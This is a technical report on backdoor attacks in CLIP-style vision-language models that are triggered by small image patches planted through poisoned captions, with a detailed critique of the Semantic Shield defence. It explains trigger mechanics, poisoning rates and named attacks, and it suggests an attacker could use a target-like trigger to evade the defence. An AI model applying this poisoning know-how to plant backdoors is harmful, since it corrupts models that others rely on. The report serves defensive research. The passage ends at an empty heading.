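# Defending CLIP-style vision-language models against backdoors triggered by small image patches

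## How a small patch can control a CLIP-style model

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and a caption that belong together get similar vectors. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). People use such models to sort images into categories, to search for pictures by description, and as components of larger systems. For example, Liu and Zhang (2025) note in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, uses an already trained CLIP image encoder and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged during its own training.

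A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image model, the trigger can be a 16×16-pixel square in one corner. Pasting that square onto a photo of a dog makes the model match the photo to captions about the attacker's chosen target, such as boats. The model still matches the unaltered photo to captions about dogs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *InverTune* that such triggers persist when others reuse the model for downstream tasks.

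### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. Each training batch of $N$ image-caption pairs yields $N \times N$ similarities, of which only $N$ belong to real pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

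The loss falls when the real pairs score higher than the mismatched ones:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}\right]
$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's captions as answers. The second does the same for each caption, with the images as answers, which makes the loss symmetric. The factor $1/\tau$ is called the logit scale. CLIP learns it along with its other parameters, starting from about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

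Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that the first sum assigns to caption $k$ for image $j$. Leaving out the constant in front, the derivative of that sum's loss with respect to $s_{jk}$ is $(p_{jk} - 1)/\tau$ for the image's own caption and $p_{jk}/\tau$ for every other caption. The gradient is therefore small for a pair that the model already matches well ($p_{jj}$ near 1) and close to its maximum size for a pair that it matches badly ($p_{jj}$ near 0). A poisoned pair, such as an image of a dog with a caption about boats, starts out badly matched, so training pulls its image and caption together strongly at first.

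CLIP classifies images using the same similarities, without further training, which is called "zero-shot" classification. To sort photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the usual benchmark, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and runs the text encoder on all 1,000 sentences. Each photo is then given the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the photo's vector. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way.

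A small change in similarity can reverse the model's answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a photo of a dog has similarity 0.28 with the dog sentence and 0.20 with the boat sentence. At a logit scale of 100, the odds for "dog" against "boat" are $e^{100 \times (0.28 - 0.20)} = e^{8}$, or about 2,981 to 1. If a trigger raises the similarity with the boat sentence by 0.10, to 0.30, and leaves the other unchanged, the odds become $e^{2}$, or about 7 to 1, in favour of "boat". The triggered photo need not strongly resemble a boat.

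### From image tokens to a summary vector

How a patch covering half a percent of the pixels can shift the vector of a whole image depends on the encoder. CLIP's image encoder is either a convolutional network (ResNet) or a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $HW/P^2$ squares of $P \times P$ pixels. The ViT-B/16 model (base size, 16-pixel squares) cuts a 224×224 image into 196 squares. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. The model puts one extra learned vector, the class token or CLS token, in front of them and uses its state after the last layer as the summary of the image. CLIP projects that summary into the space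 that images and captions share.

Each layer of the transformer has two parts. In the first, self-attention, every token gathers information from all the others. In the second, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token by itself. Information from a corner of the image can therefore reach the CLS token only through self-attention, which for the CLS token computes

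$$
\text{output} = \sum_{j} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}
$$

The query vector $q$ comes from the CLS token, the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ come from token $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_j$ sum to 1, and they are what people usually mean by a model's attention to part of an image. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned maps.

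A patch of 16×16 pixels covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or about 0.5%. If it lines up with the grid of a ViT-B/16, as it does in the upper left corner, it fills exactly one image token; otherwise it overlaps up to four. If the CLS token spread its attention evenly over itself and the 196 image tokens, the patch's token would also get a weight of about 0.5%. But attention weights depend exponentially on the scores ($q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$), just as the odds between captions do. If the patch token's score is 5 higher than each of the others, its weight rises to 43%. Training can therefore, in principle, make a tiny region strongly influence the image summary without changing how the encoder handles images that lack the patch.

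That arithmetic shows only a possible mechanism, although He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* that patch attacks mainly affect attention heads. A patch can also work without a vision transformer. The first backdoored CLIP-style models used a ResNet-50, which has no image tokens at its input and uses attention only in a final pooling step.

### How poisoned captions create the association

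The attacker pastes the same trigger onto varied, ordinary images and pairs them with captions about the target. Someone assembling training data from the web then collects these pairs along with millions of unaltered ones. The poisoning rate is the share of altered pairs in the training data.

Training pulls an image's vector towards its caption's vector, whether the pair is clean or poisoned. The poisoned images show varied subjects, such as dogs, kitchens and streets, which also appear in many clean pairs whose accurate captions counteract that pull. The trigger appears only with captions about the target, so the encoder can lower its loss on the poisoned pairs, while barely raising it on the clean ones, by associating the trigger with the target. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) bases its defence on this pattern in the data, observing that the trigger lands on a paw in one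 image and on teeth in another, so it is not consistently paired with any one part of an object. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes the result as a spurious correlation between the trigger and the target class's caption, in a model that performs normally on benign inputs.

The loss only requires the two vectors of a pair to agree, so training could move the caption's vector towards the image's and leave the image encoder clean, a complication that ordinary classifiers do not have. Varied captions make this less likely, because shifting the vectors of many different sentences is harder than shifting the vector of any image that carries the patch.

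### The first demonstration

Most of this reasoning goes back to Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, who were the first to study the attack on models trained on images and text together. They trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, with a 16×16 checkerboard in the upper left corner as the trigger. To average out chance they trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took nearly 10,000 GPU hours. The plotted results run from 150 to 1,500 poisoned images, or 0.005% to 0.05% of the data. (Their text puts the lowest rate at 0.0005%, which would be 15 images and looks like a slip.)

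With 0.01% of the training images poisoned (300 in 3 million), the attack on zero-shot classification succeeded half the time. No poisoned model had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one. Earlier attacks on supervised classifiers that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of the training data. Later papers often cite a smaller number from the same work, three images in 3 million, but that number is for a different attack. That attack uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one image that the attacker picked in advance, with 40% probability.

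With 300 poisoned images and the batch size of 1,024 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. Over 30 passes through the data, the model processes 90 million examples, of which about 9,000 are poisoned.

Estimating success rates took many models, so the follow-up experiments instead measured how much more similar the vectors of two triggered images are than those of two ordinary images. Random image pairs had a similarity of about 0.1, while pairs with the trigger on both images had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. Triggered images therefore cluster tightly whatever they show, and some defences look for this side effect.

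Several of these follow-up results bear on what a defence must cope with.

- Size: a patch of 2×2 pixels did not work and one of 4×4 did. Success rose up to 16×16 and then levelled off or fell slightly.
- Position: below about 300 poisoned images a fixed corner worked better. Above that, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared at test time.
- Amount of clean data: 300 poisoned images had nearly the same effect in a training set of 50,000 as in one of 3 million. With 75, the effect weakened once the set passed a million.
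- Model size: models with 1 million parameters never picked up the backdoor, while those with 30 million always did.

The third result suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, at least above some threshold. If so, diluting them in a larger data set offers little protection. The evidence only covers data sets of up to 3 million pairs, though, and CLIP's own training set is over a hundred times larger. Carlini and Terzis wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody yet used such classifiers where security was critical. Three years later, Ishmam and Thomas listed navigation, health care, worksite safety and disinformation detection among the uses of CLIP-style models.

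### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a small set of attacks, many of them first built for ordinary image classifiers. The most important difference between these attacks for this report is whether the trigger covers one region or the whole image.

Local triggers:

- BadNets patch: a fixed square pasted on the image, after Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who showed that a network can score well on its user's tests and still misbehave on inputs that an attacker chose.
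- BadCLIP: a 16×16 patch whose pixels Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, optimise until triggered images already lie close to the target's real images and captions, which leaves fine-tuning on clean data little to correct.

Global triggers:

- Blended: a faint overlay of a second picture or of random noise, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017).
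- SIG: a weak sinusoidal wave added to the image, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019).
- WaNet: a small, smooth warp of the whole picture, which people rarely notice, from *WaNet* (2021).
- BPP: coarser colour values plus dithering, which Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, chose because human vision is poor at detecting the change.
- BadVision: imperceptible noise that Liu and Zhang optimise first and then plant by fine-tuning the image encoder.

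Two attacks by different authors are called BadCLIP. *BadCLIP* (2023) presents one that works through prompt learning (the tuning of learned inputs to a pre-trained CLIP). In this report, BadCLIP means the other attack, the optimised patch, unless prompt learning is specified.

Unlike the other attacks, BadVision also aims to make the encoder's detailed output for a triggered image match its output for one chosen target picture, so that a model like LLaVA describes the target picture instead of the real one. Poisoned captions do this badly. When Liu and Zhang planted Carlini and Terzis's patch attack in a CLIP ViT-B/32, the average similarity of triggered photos to the target picture rose only from 0.232 to 0.265. A caption about bananas ties the trigger to the category but doesn't specify the rest of the picture. The category is enough for zero-shot classification, the task used in most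 tests in the defence literature.

### How to score an attack and a defence

Nearly every evaluation reports two metrics. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly, usually zero-shot on ImageNet. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. ASR excludes images from the target class because classifying them correctly would look like a successful attack. One poisoned CLIP model in *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, is still usable on clean images, with a CA of 57.5%, but has an ASR of 99.2%.

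A defence has to lower the attack success rate while maintaining accuracy, so neither number is informative alone. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector may have an attack success rate of zero, but its accuracy on 1,000 equally frequent classes is 0.1%.

Retrieval tests use a different measure, Hit@k. The model gets a triggered image and ranks a collection of captions by similarity. Hit@k is the share of triggered images for which a caption about the target is among the top $k$, so a lower value is better for the defender. It never decreases as $k$ grows, and it also depends on how many captions the collection holds and how many of them are about the target, so Hit@1 in one study is not comparable to Hit@10 in another.

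### What the defender controls

Defences differ most in what they require the defender to have, and there are broadly three cases.

Some defenders train the model themselves. They hold the data, including the poisoned pairs, and can filter it, give some pairs less weight, or change the loss. This is the natural position for defending against the attacker that Carlini and Terzis describe, who slips pairs into a web-scale data set and has no control over what happens next. Ishmam and Thomas assume the same kind of attacker, who also does not know the model's architecture or training settings.

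Some users download a finished model instead of training their own. They have its weights and perhaps some clean image-caption pairs, but probably no example of the trigger. In the attack Liang and colleagues describe, the attacker fine-tunes a clean CLIP on poisoned pairs and publishes the result. Because the attacker controls this training, safeguards that work only during training can't protect the people who download the model. They can still inspect the weights for signs of tampering or fine-tune them on clean pairs. Liang and colleagues note that the same optimised patch can also spread through a poisoned data set that the victim uses for training, so the threats to people who download models and people who train them overlap to some extent.

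A third group of defenders can work only with the model's inputs and outputs, and cannot read attention weights or change parameters, for example when a company rents access to a model on someone else's servers. They can alter an image before submitting it, compare the answers to several versions, or reject images that produce odd results. Some defences that run at the time of use are therefore unavailable to them. The one that He and colleagues propose requires no retraining, but it detects and repairs individual attention heads, so the defender must be able to see and change the encoder's internal computations while it processes an image.

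## The case for constraining attention during training

A defender who trains the model can try to stop a backdoor from forming instead of removing it later. For vision transformers, one proposal is to penalise attention on image regions unrelated to the caption. The CLS token takes in a sum of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention, so a trigger whose token gets little attention can add little to that sum, whatever the trigger looks like.

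For a single attention head, the limit is exact. Let $a$ be the weight on the trigger's token, $v$ that token's value vector, and $\bar v$ the output that the head would give if the token were absent. Then

$$
\text{output} = (1-a)\,\bar v + a\,v = \bar v + a\,(v - \bar v)
$$

If no value vector is longer than $V$ and the trigger patch receives attention weight $a$, the trigger shifts the output by at most $2aV$. When attention is spread evenly, the patch's weight is 0.5% and the shift is at most 1% of $V$. A modest lead in attention score can raise the patch's weight to 43%, which raises the limit to 86% of $V$.

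Constraining attention during training appeals to defenders because they don't need to know the trigger, the target or which pairs are poisoned. It also fits what researchers see in backdoored models. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which studies pretrained image encoders, uses the term "attention hijacking" for how a trigger dominates the encoder's output while the rest of the image contributes almost nothing.

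However, the limit applies to one head in one layer, and a ViT-B/16 has twelve layers. In an early layer, a token showing grass can pick up information from the trigger's token and later pass it to the CLS token, without the CLS token attending to the trigger directly. A penalty on attention therefore has to cover attention between image tokens as well as attention from the CLS token, or some information about the trigger can still leak through. Training can also lengthen the trigger's value vector to make up for a low attention weight.

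### Semantic Shield step by step

Semantic Shield, by Ishmam and Thomas, is the main worked-out defence of this kind. It compares image regions with *knowledge elements* (KEs), short descriptions of parts or attributes, such as "paws" or "green grass". Many categories share these elements, and a trigger pasted on varied images should not correlate with any one of them. The model should attend only to regions that match a KE.

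Before training starts, a language model, Vicuna-13B, lists 25 KEs for each caption. For the caption "A black and brown dog digging at an object on a dirt ground", the KEs include a sharp paw, a long tail and a fur coat. Vicuna receives only the text, so some of the KEs it lists will not be visible in the image. Ishmam and Thomas therefore fine-tune an image encoder and a text encoder on a small proxy set of image-text pairs, use them to compare each KE with the image, and keep the five best matches.

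Next, the model learns which image tokens go with which KEs. Nobody has labelled the tokens, so the training signal applies to the image as a whole. For image $i$ and category $c$ (on data without categories, each caption counts as its own category), Ishmam and Thomas define a best-match score and a worst-match score:

$$
\omega_i^c = \max_{q}\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{m} I_p \cdot K_q^c\right), \qquad \hat\omega_i^c = \min_{q}\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{m} I_p \cdot K_q^c\right)
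$$

Here $I_p$ is the vector of image token $p$, $K_q^c$ is the vector of the $q$-th KE of category $c$, and an image has $n$ tokens and a category $m$ KEs. The alignment loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{KE} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[y_i^c \log \sigma(\omega_i^c) + (1-y_i^c)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat\omega_i^c)\big)\Big]
$$

where $y_i^c$ is 1 if category $c$ belongs to image $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss pulls an image towards the best-matching KE of its own category and away from the worst-matching KE of every other category. Using the worst match for other categories spares the shared KEs: a photo of a dog should not lose its similarity to "paws" because cats also have them.

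Alignment by itself doesn't stop the model from using the trigger, so a second loss ties attention to the alignment scores. With $\alpha$ for attention, it reads

$$
\mathcal{L}_{Attention} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[\alpha_i^c \log \sigma(\alpha_i^c\,\omega_i^c) + (1-\alpha_i^c)\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_i^c\,\hat\omega_i^c)\big)\Big]
$$

The last step adjusts the contrastive loss, which still pulls every poisoned image towards its false caption. Semantic Shield multiplies each image's contribution to that loss by a weight, $\lambda_i = \max_c \omega_i^c$, so that poorly aligned pairs count for less. The full method minimises the weighted contrastive loss plus the attention loss. It leaves out the alignment loss, although the attention loss depends on alignment scores that the model has to learn. Ishmam and Thomas say the model learns the alignment first and uses it later,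 but they don't give a schedule.

### What the printed formulas compute

The stated aim is that a token matching no KE should have little effect on the image vector, but the notation is hard to reconcile with this. The score $\omega_i^c$ takes a maximum over $q$ of a quantity that already sums over $q$, and it also sums over all the image's tokens, which leaves one number per image and category. Attention is indexed by image and category but not by token, layer or head, although a transformer computes attention between tokens and has no categories inside it. A loss with only one score per image couldn't distinguish the trigger's token from one showing a paw. The method's overview diagram, however, refers to attention weights per token, so the natural fix is to give each token its own attention $\alpha_p$ and its own score $\omega_p$.

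A toy case with two tokens, one showing the object and one the trigger, tests this reading. Suppose there is only one KE, so the best and worst match coincide, and leave out the factor $1/2N$. The loss then comes to:

| Attention on object / trigger | Loss if scores are 2 and −2 | Loss if scores are 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

The attention loss falls when attention moves away from the trigger, as it should, but it hardly falls when the scores are weakly separated. It therefore depends on the alignment having already worked.

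Two tokens flatter the formula, however. In the one-KE case each token's term simplifies to

$$
\ell(\alpha) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\alpha\omega}\right) - \alpha^2\omega, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\alpha} = \omega\,\big(\sigma(\alpha\omega) - 2\alpha\big)
$$

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the slope is about $\omega/2$, so more attention on a well-matched token raises the loss and more attention on a badly matched one lowers it. At scores of 2 and −2, these effects reverse only once a token holds between a fifth and a third of all the attention, far more than the 0.5% average in a ViT-B/16 with 197 tokens. With one trigger token scoring −2 and the other 196 scoring 2, reducing attention on the trigger from 43% to an even share raises the loss from 137.15 to 137.53, so the formula, taken literally, rewards the backdoored model for attending to the trigger.

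This is probably a fault in the write-up, not the experiment, since the published attention maps show the defended model ignoring the patch. The code may rescale the weights or use a different loss. A penalty as simple as $-\sum_p \alpha_p\omega_p$ would push attention towards matching tokens at any weight. Anyone building on the method should check the code that Ishmam and Thomas link to before relying on the equations.

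The weight $\lambda_i$ has a similar problem because its printed formula takes the best score over all categories. A dog photo with a caption about a boat matches the KEs for dogs very well, so it would keep nearly its full weight. The score has to use only the KEs of the image's own caption to expose the mismatch. The printed contrastive loss for a single image also lacks a logarithm in its first term.

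### The attack results

Ishmam and Thomas pair a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet with a BERT-style text encoder. They train both for 30 epochs, with a batch size of 128, on two sets of captioned photos. COCO has about 123,000 images and 80 labelled object categories, and Flickr30k has about 32,000 images and no category labels. Each image has five captions. The attacker poisons 0.01% of the training data by adding a trigger to each poisoned image and pairing it with a caption that mentions the target class. They measure Hit@k on 100 triggered images.

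The comparison includes three other defences. Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to isolate poisoned examples by their unusual gradients, CleanCLIP realigns the image and text representations separately, and RoCLIP, in Ishmam and Thomas's own re-implementation, trains on altered versions of the images and captions. For the patch trigger, they report these percentages:

| Training | COCO Hit@1 | COCO Hit@10 | Flickr30k Hit@1 | Flickr30k Hit@10 |
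|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.66 | 95.43 | 91.97 | 98.21 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 6.23 | 12.21 | 4.67 | 4.06 |
| CleanCLIP | 5.35 | 17.89 | 2.20 | 5.05 |
| RoCLIP | 0.7 | 1.94 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| KE alignment only | 9.0 | 21.90 | 16.10 | 41.09 |
| Attention loss only | 4.20 | 6.01 | 1.20 | 3.01 |
| Weighting and KE alignment | 1.9 | not given | 0.95 | not given |
| Weighting and attention loss (full method) | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

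The full method also reduces Hit@1, Hit@5 and Hit@10 to zero for BPP and WaNet, the two global triggers in the study. It keeps retrieval accuracy on clean images close to that of the undefended model, whereas RoCLIP lowers that accuracy considerably.

KE alignment alone is the weakest version and does worse than CleanCLIP on both data sets. The attention loss does much better, lowering Hit@1 on COCO from 90.66 to 4.20 without any weighting, which is the strongest apparent evidence that constraining attention works. But weighting combined with KE alignment, which Ishmam and Thomas report only in their supplement, reaches 1.9 with no attention loss. Replacing KE alignment with the attention loss lowers that to 0.9, a difference of one test image in a hundred, and using all three parts gives 1.1. The table has no row for weighting alone, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from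 giving mismatched pairs less influence, which is closer to filtering the data than to steering attention.

Ishmam and Thomas also test an attack with no trigger, in which unaltered photos of dogs carry captions about boats and photos of trains carry captions about zebras. These images have no patch to ignore, yet the attention loss alone lowers Hit@1 for the dog photos on COCO from 77.12 to 0.63. Hit@10 falls less, from 99.56 to 69.42, but adding weighting lowers it to 6.45. So the attention loss must do something besides steering the model away from a patch, perhaps making it rely more on parts of the image that it can name. That effect could also explain part of the loss's success against patches.

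Some of the method's details seem to matter little. Hit@1 for the COCO patch is 0.9 with three KEs per image, 0.9 with five and 0.1 with seven, and it stays at 0.9 when Mistral-7B replaces Vicuna as the language model. Ishmam and Thomas interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the content of the KEs contributes little. They don't report a run with KEs shuffled between images, which would distinguish the two explanations.

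### How much weight the numbers can bear

The fall from over 90% to about 1% is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences in the table could be. If one of 100 test images retrieves a target caption, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, and if none do, it could still be as high as about 3%. The gap between CleanCLIP (5.35) and the attention loss (4.20) on COCO is therefore too small to rank them. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Carlini and Terzis averaged over many models for this reason, whereas Ishmam and Thomas give a single figure per setting with no measure of spread.

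Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. With 100 images, every result should be a whole percentage, yet the table contains 90.66 and 5.35. Averaging over several runs would explain this, but Ishmam and Thomas don't mention doing so. In some rows Hit@k also falls as $k$ grows, which a cumulative measure can't do. For Anti-Backdoor Learning on Flickr30k, the values are 4.67, 2.21 and 4.06 at $k = 1$, 5 and 10, and for the attention loss they fall from 3.12 at $k = 5$ to 3.01 at $k = 10$. The errors are small and don't affect the main result, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables closely.

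The most serious puzzle is how few poisoned examples the attack seems to need. Flickr30k has about 32,000 images and 159,000 image-caption pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% is about three images, or 16 pairs. For COCO it is 12 images, or 62 pairs. Ishmam and Thomas also lower the rate on COCO to 0.001%, which is one image or six pairs, and their plot still shows the patch attack succeeding at least about 86% of the time. Carlini and Terzis needed 300 poisoned images to succeed half the time, and at that number the amount of clean data hardly mattered. The set-ups differ in other ways (Ishmam and Thomas start from a trained image encoder and measure retrieval instead of classification), but those differences would have to explain a very large gap.

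The rates may be fractions printed with a percent sign, in which case 0.01% means 1%, or about 320 images on Flickr30k. If the printed rate is right, the defence only had to suppress a handful of examples, which would be little evidence of how well it works against several hundred.

For COCO, Ishmam and Thomas generate KEs from the names of the 80 object categories, and the alignment loss uses labels for the categories each photo contains. They don't say whether a poisoned photo of a dog keeps its true label. If it does, the defence has a correct description of the picture that the attacker didn't alter, which someone collecting data from the web would lack. Flickr30k is the fairer test because its KEs come from the captions alone, and the full method does at least as well there.

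### What the trigger and the images have to be like

Semantic Shield depends on the trigger's region not consistently matching any KE. Ishmam and Thomas expect this for two reasons. The first is their assumption that the trigger is placed at random, often where the image shows nothing that a KE describes. The second is that when the trigger does cover something nameable, that thing varies from image to image. The first reason fails if the attacker always uses the same corner, and the patch in the paper's own sample images is in the bottom right.

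A deeper problem is that the KEs come from the caption, and all the poisoned captions are about the target. In the method's illustration, a poisoned photo has the caption "A boat floating outside", from which the language model generates KEs such as a propeller, sails and water. The trigger is the only region that the poisoned photos share. The alignment loss pulls the image's tokens towards the KEs of its caption, so it could teach the model to associate the trigger with sails. The attention loss would then protect the trigger's influence instead of limiting it.

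Two features of the method work against this. It keeps only the five KEs that best match the picture, which should favour "water" or "green grass" over "propeller". Many clean images also contain water and grass, and they teach the model what those look like. Ishmam and Thomas rely on the second point, arguing that the model shouldn't tie the KEs to the trigger because other categories share them. Still, KE alignment performs poorly on its own, as one would expect if some of this wrong learning took place. Adding the alignment loss to the full method also makes it slightly worse, which Ishmam and Thomas attribute to image tokens that match no KE.

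An attacker could try to exploit this weakness with a trigger that resembles part of the target, such as a small picture of a sail. By the method's own standard, the model should attend to such a patch. Ishmam and Thomas tested a plain patch, not one designed to look like a KE or optimised to resemble the target.

The selection step also has a hidden assumption: to choose five KEs out of 25, the defender must already have an image encoder and a text encoder that can measure how well a description fits a picture. If those encoders are clean, the defender could also use them to check the captions directly, and a caption about boats would score badly against a photo of a dog. If they were trained on poisoned data, the attacker may control which KEs are selected. Ishmam and Thomas mention only a small proxy data set for this purpose and don't compare their method with direct filtering by the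 same encoders.

The defence also needs images with parts that a language model can guess from the caption. Ishmam and Thomas acknowledge that it may work less well on charts or abstract text, which have no clear KEs. They also leave open the possibility of attacking the language model through captions, since the defence copies untrusted captions into the model's prompt. Their check on KE quality, in the supplement, addresses neither point. A language model picked the right caption for a set of KEs from five candidates 91% of the time, and the right set of KEs for a caption 93% of the time. This shows that KEs fit their captions but not that they fit the images, and a good fit to the caption is a problem when the pair is poisoned.

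COCO and Flickr30k are also easy cases, because people wrote their captions to describe what the photos show. Text from the web often names a product, a place or an event and describes little that is visible. The added computation is a smaller obstacle. Generating the KEs for Flickr30k with Mistral-7B took 30 minutes, and training needs one extra pass through the text encoder per iteration. At the same speed, generating KEs for the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP would take about 52 days, though splitting the work across machines would shorten this.

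### Other ways to penalise attention

Only one attention regulariser designed against backdoors in contrastive vision-language models appears to have been published by October 2026. Several papers measure the attention patterns that such a regulariser would act on, but they use these measurements to detect triggered inputs or poisoned data.

The simplest candidate is entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads:

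$$
H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j
$$

Attention entropy is 0 when one token takes all the attention and $\ln 197 \approx 5.28$ when 197 tokens share it equally. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an "attention collapse" in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. The trigger draws attention away from the content the task needs, and the paper's method uses this to find and remove poisoned fine-tuning data. A training-time version would penalise low entropy to make the model spread its attention over more of the image.

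Penalizing low attention entropy can penalize a clean photo more than a triggered one. Suppose the trigger takes 43% of the attention and the other 196 tokens share the rest equally. The entropy is 3.69. If the model instead attends equally to the ten tokens that cover a bird in a clean photo, and to nothing else, the entropy is only $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Semantic Shield avoids this problem, at least in principle, because it depends on where the attention goes as well as how concentrated it is.

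Attention entropy may not reliably reveal backdoors. *TCAP* (2026) finds, in an idealised analysis of multimodal language models, that entropy must be low when attention concentrates entirely on a patch, but that other backdoors produce no significant drop. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds similar average attention entropy in clean and backdoored text models, even after attacks that deliberately strengthen attention to the trigger. Those measurements used inputs without the trigger, so entropy could still drop on triggered inputs, but average entropy on clean data is of little use as a warning sign during training.

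A second candidate would keep the attention heads from all attending to the same place. In a vision transformer, different heads normally attend to different regions of an image. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a trigger makes them all converge on one small region and differ more than usual in how sharply they focus, and it uses both signs to detect triggered images. A penalty on overlap between heads would counter the convergence, but it would still let one head attend to the trigger as long as the others attended elsewhere. That one head may be enough for the attack to succeed, depending on how much it contributes to the image vector. Heads can also overlap for good reason, for instance when a photo contains a single small object.

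Random masking constrains attention less directly. *BackdoorIDS* masks an increasing share of an image at inference and tracks the encoder's output. For a triggered image, the output barely changes at first because the trigger dominates it. Once the mask covers nearly half of the trigger, the backdoor fails and the output changes sharply. During training, a defender could drop random image tokens so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This would reduce the model's exposure to the trigger but wouldn't separate the trigger from clean content. If training dropped half the tokens, a trigger that fills one token would survive half the time, so over 30 passes through the data, the model would still train on each poisoned image with its trigger about 15 times.

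Work on text models comes closer to a training-time constraint. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds attention heads that behave abnormally and aligns them with the others. It also reports on a rival method, PURE, which removes heads whose attention varies little. PURE works well when the trigger is a particular word and less well when it is a sentence, a syntactic pattern or a style, because there is no specific token for attention to concentrate on. A small image patch resembles the single word in this respect, so it is a favourable case for attention-based defences.

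### What has followed since 2024

Later work supports the observation behind Semantic Shield, that triggers draw a model's attention, more than it supports the method. *DetectViT*, *BackdoorIDS* and the work on attention collapse all describe this effect in models that Ishmam and Thomas did not study. None of them trains a contrastive model with a penalty on attention, so they don't show that such a penalty would stop a backdoor from forming.

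There is no known independent re-test of Semantic Shield either. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) compares defences against nine attacks. It includes two other methods that act during training, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, but not Semantic Shield. The evidence for Semantic Shield therefore still comes from one team's experiments with two fairly small data sets and one image encoder.

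*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), the most similar later work, keeps Semantic Shield's fine-grained matching but drops its constraint on attention. It represents each image and each caption as a set of detailed features and measures the distance between the sets by optimal transport, which finds the least total change needed to turn one set into the other. It uses this distance to give images new captions during pre-training and to align the details of images and texts. According to its abstract, the method lowers attack success and gives better zero-shot accuracy than earlier methods that compared only whole images with whole captions. Replacing a false caption removes the cause of the bad association, whereas Semantic Shield has to weaken the effect of a caption it leaves in place.

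*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* also aims to make the model ignore what doesn't help its task, but it works on features instead of attention. It adds learned inputs to the image encoder's layers and trains them to push the deeper layers away from the features they originally encoded, while a classification loss preserves the features that help predict the class. This method doesn't require deciding which region of an image deserves attention or listing nameable parts.

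## The case for finding the triggered images

A defender can also target the triggered images instead of the model's attention. If none of them enter the training data, no backdoor forms, however the trigger would have affected the model. If the model already has a backdoor, the defender can try to catch triggered images as people submit them. In both cases, the defender has to tell triggered images from clean ones without knowing what the trigger looks like.

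### Distrusting the captions

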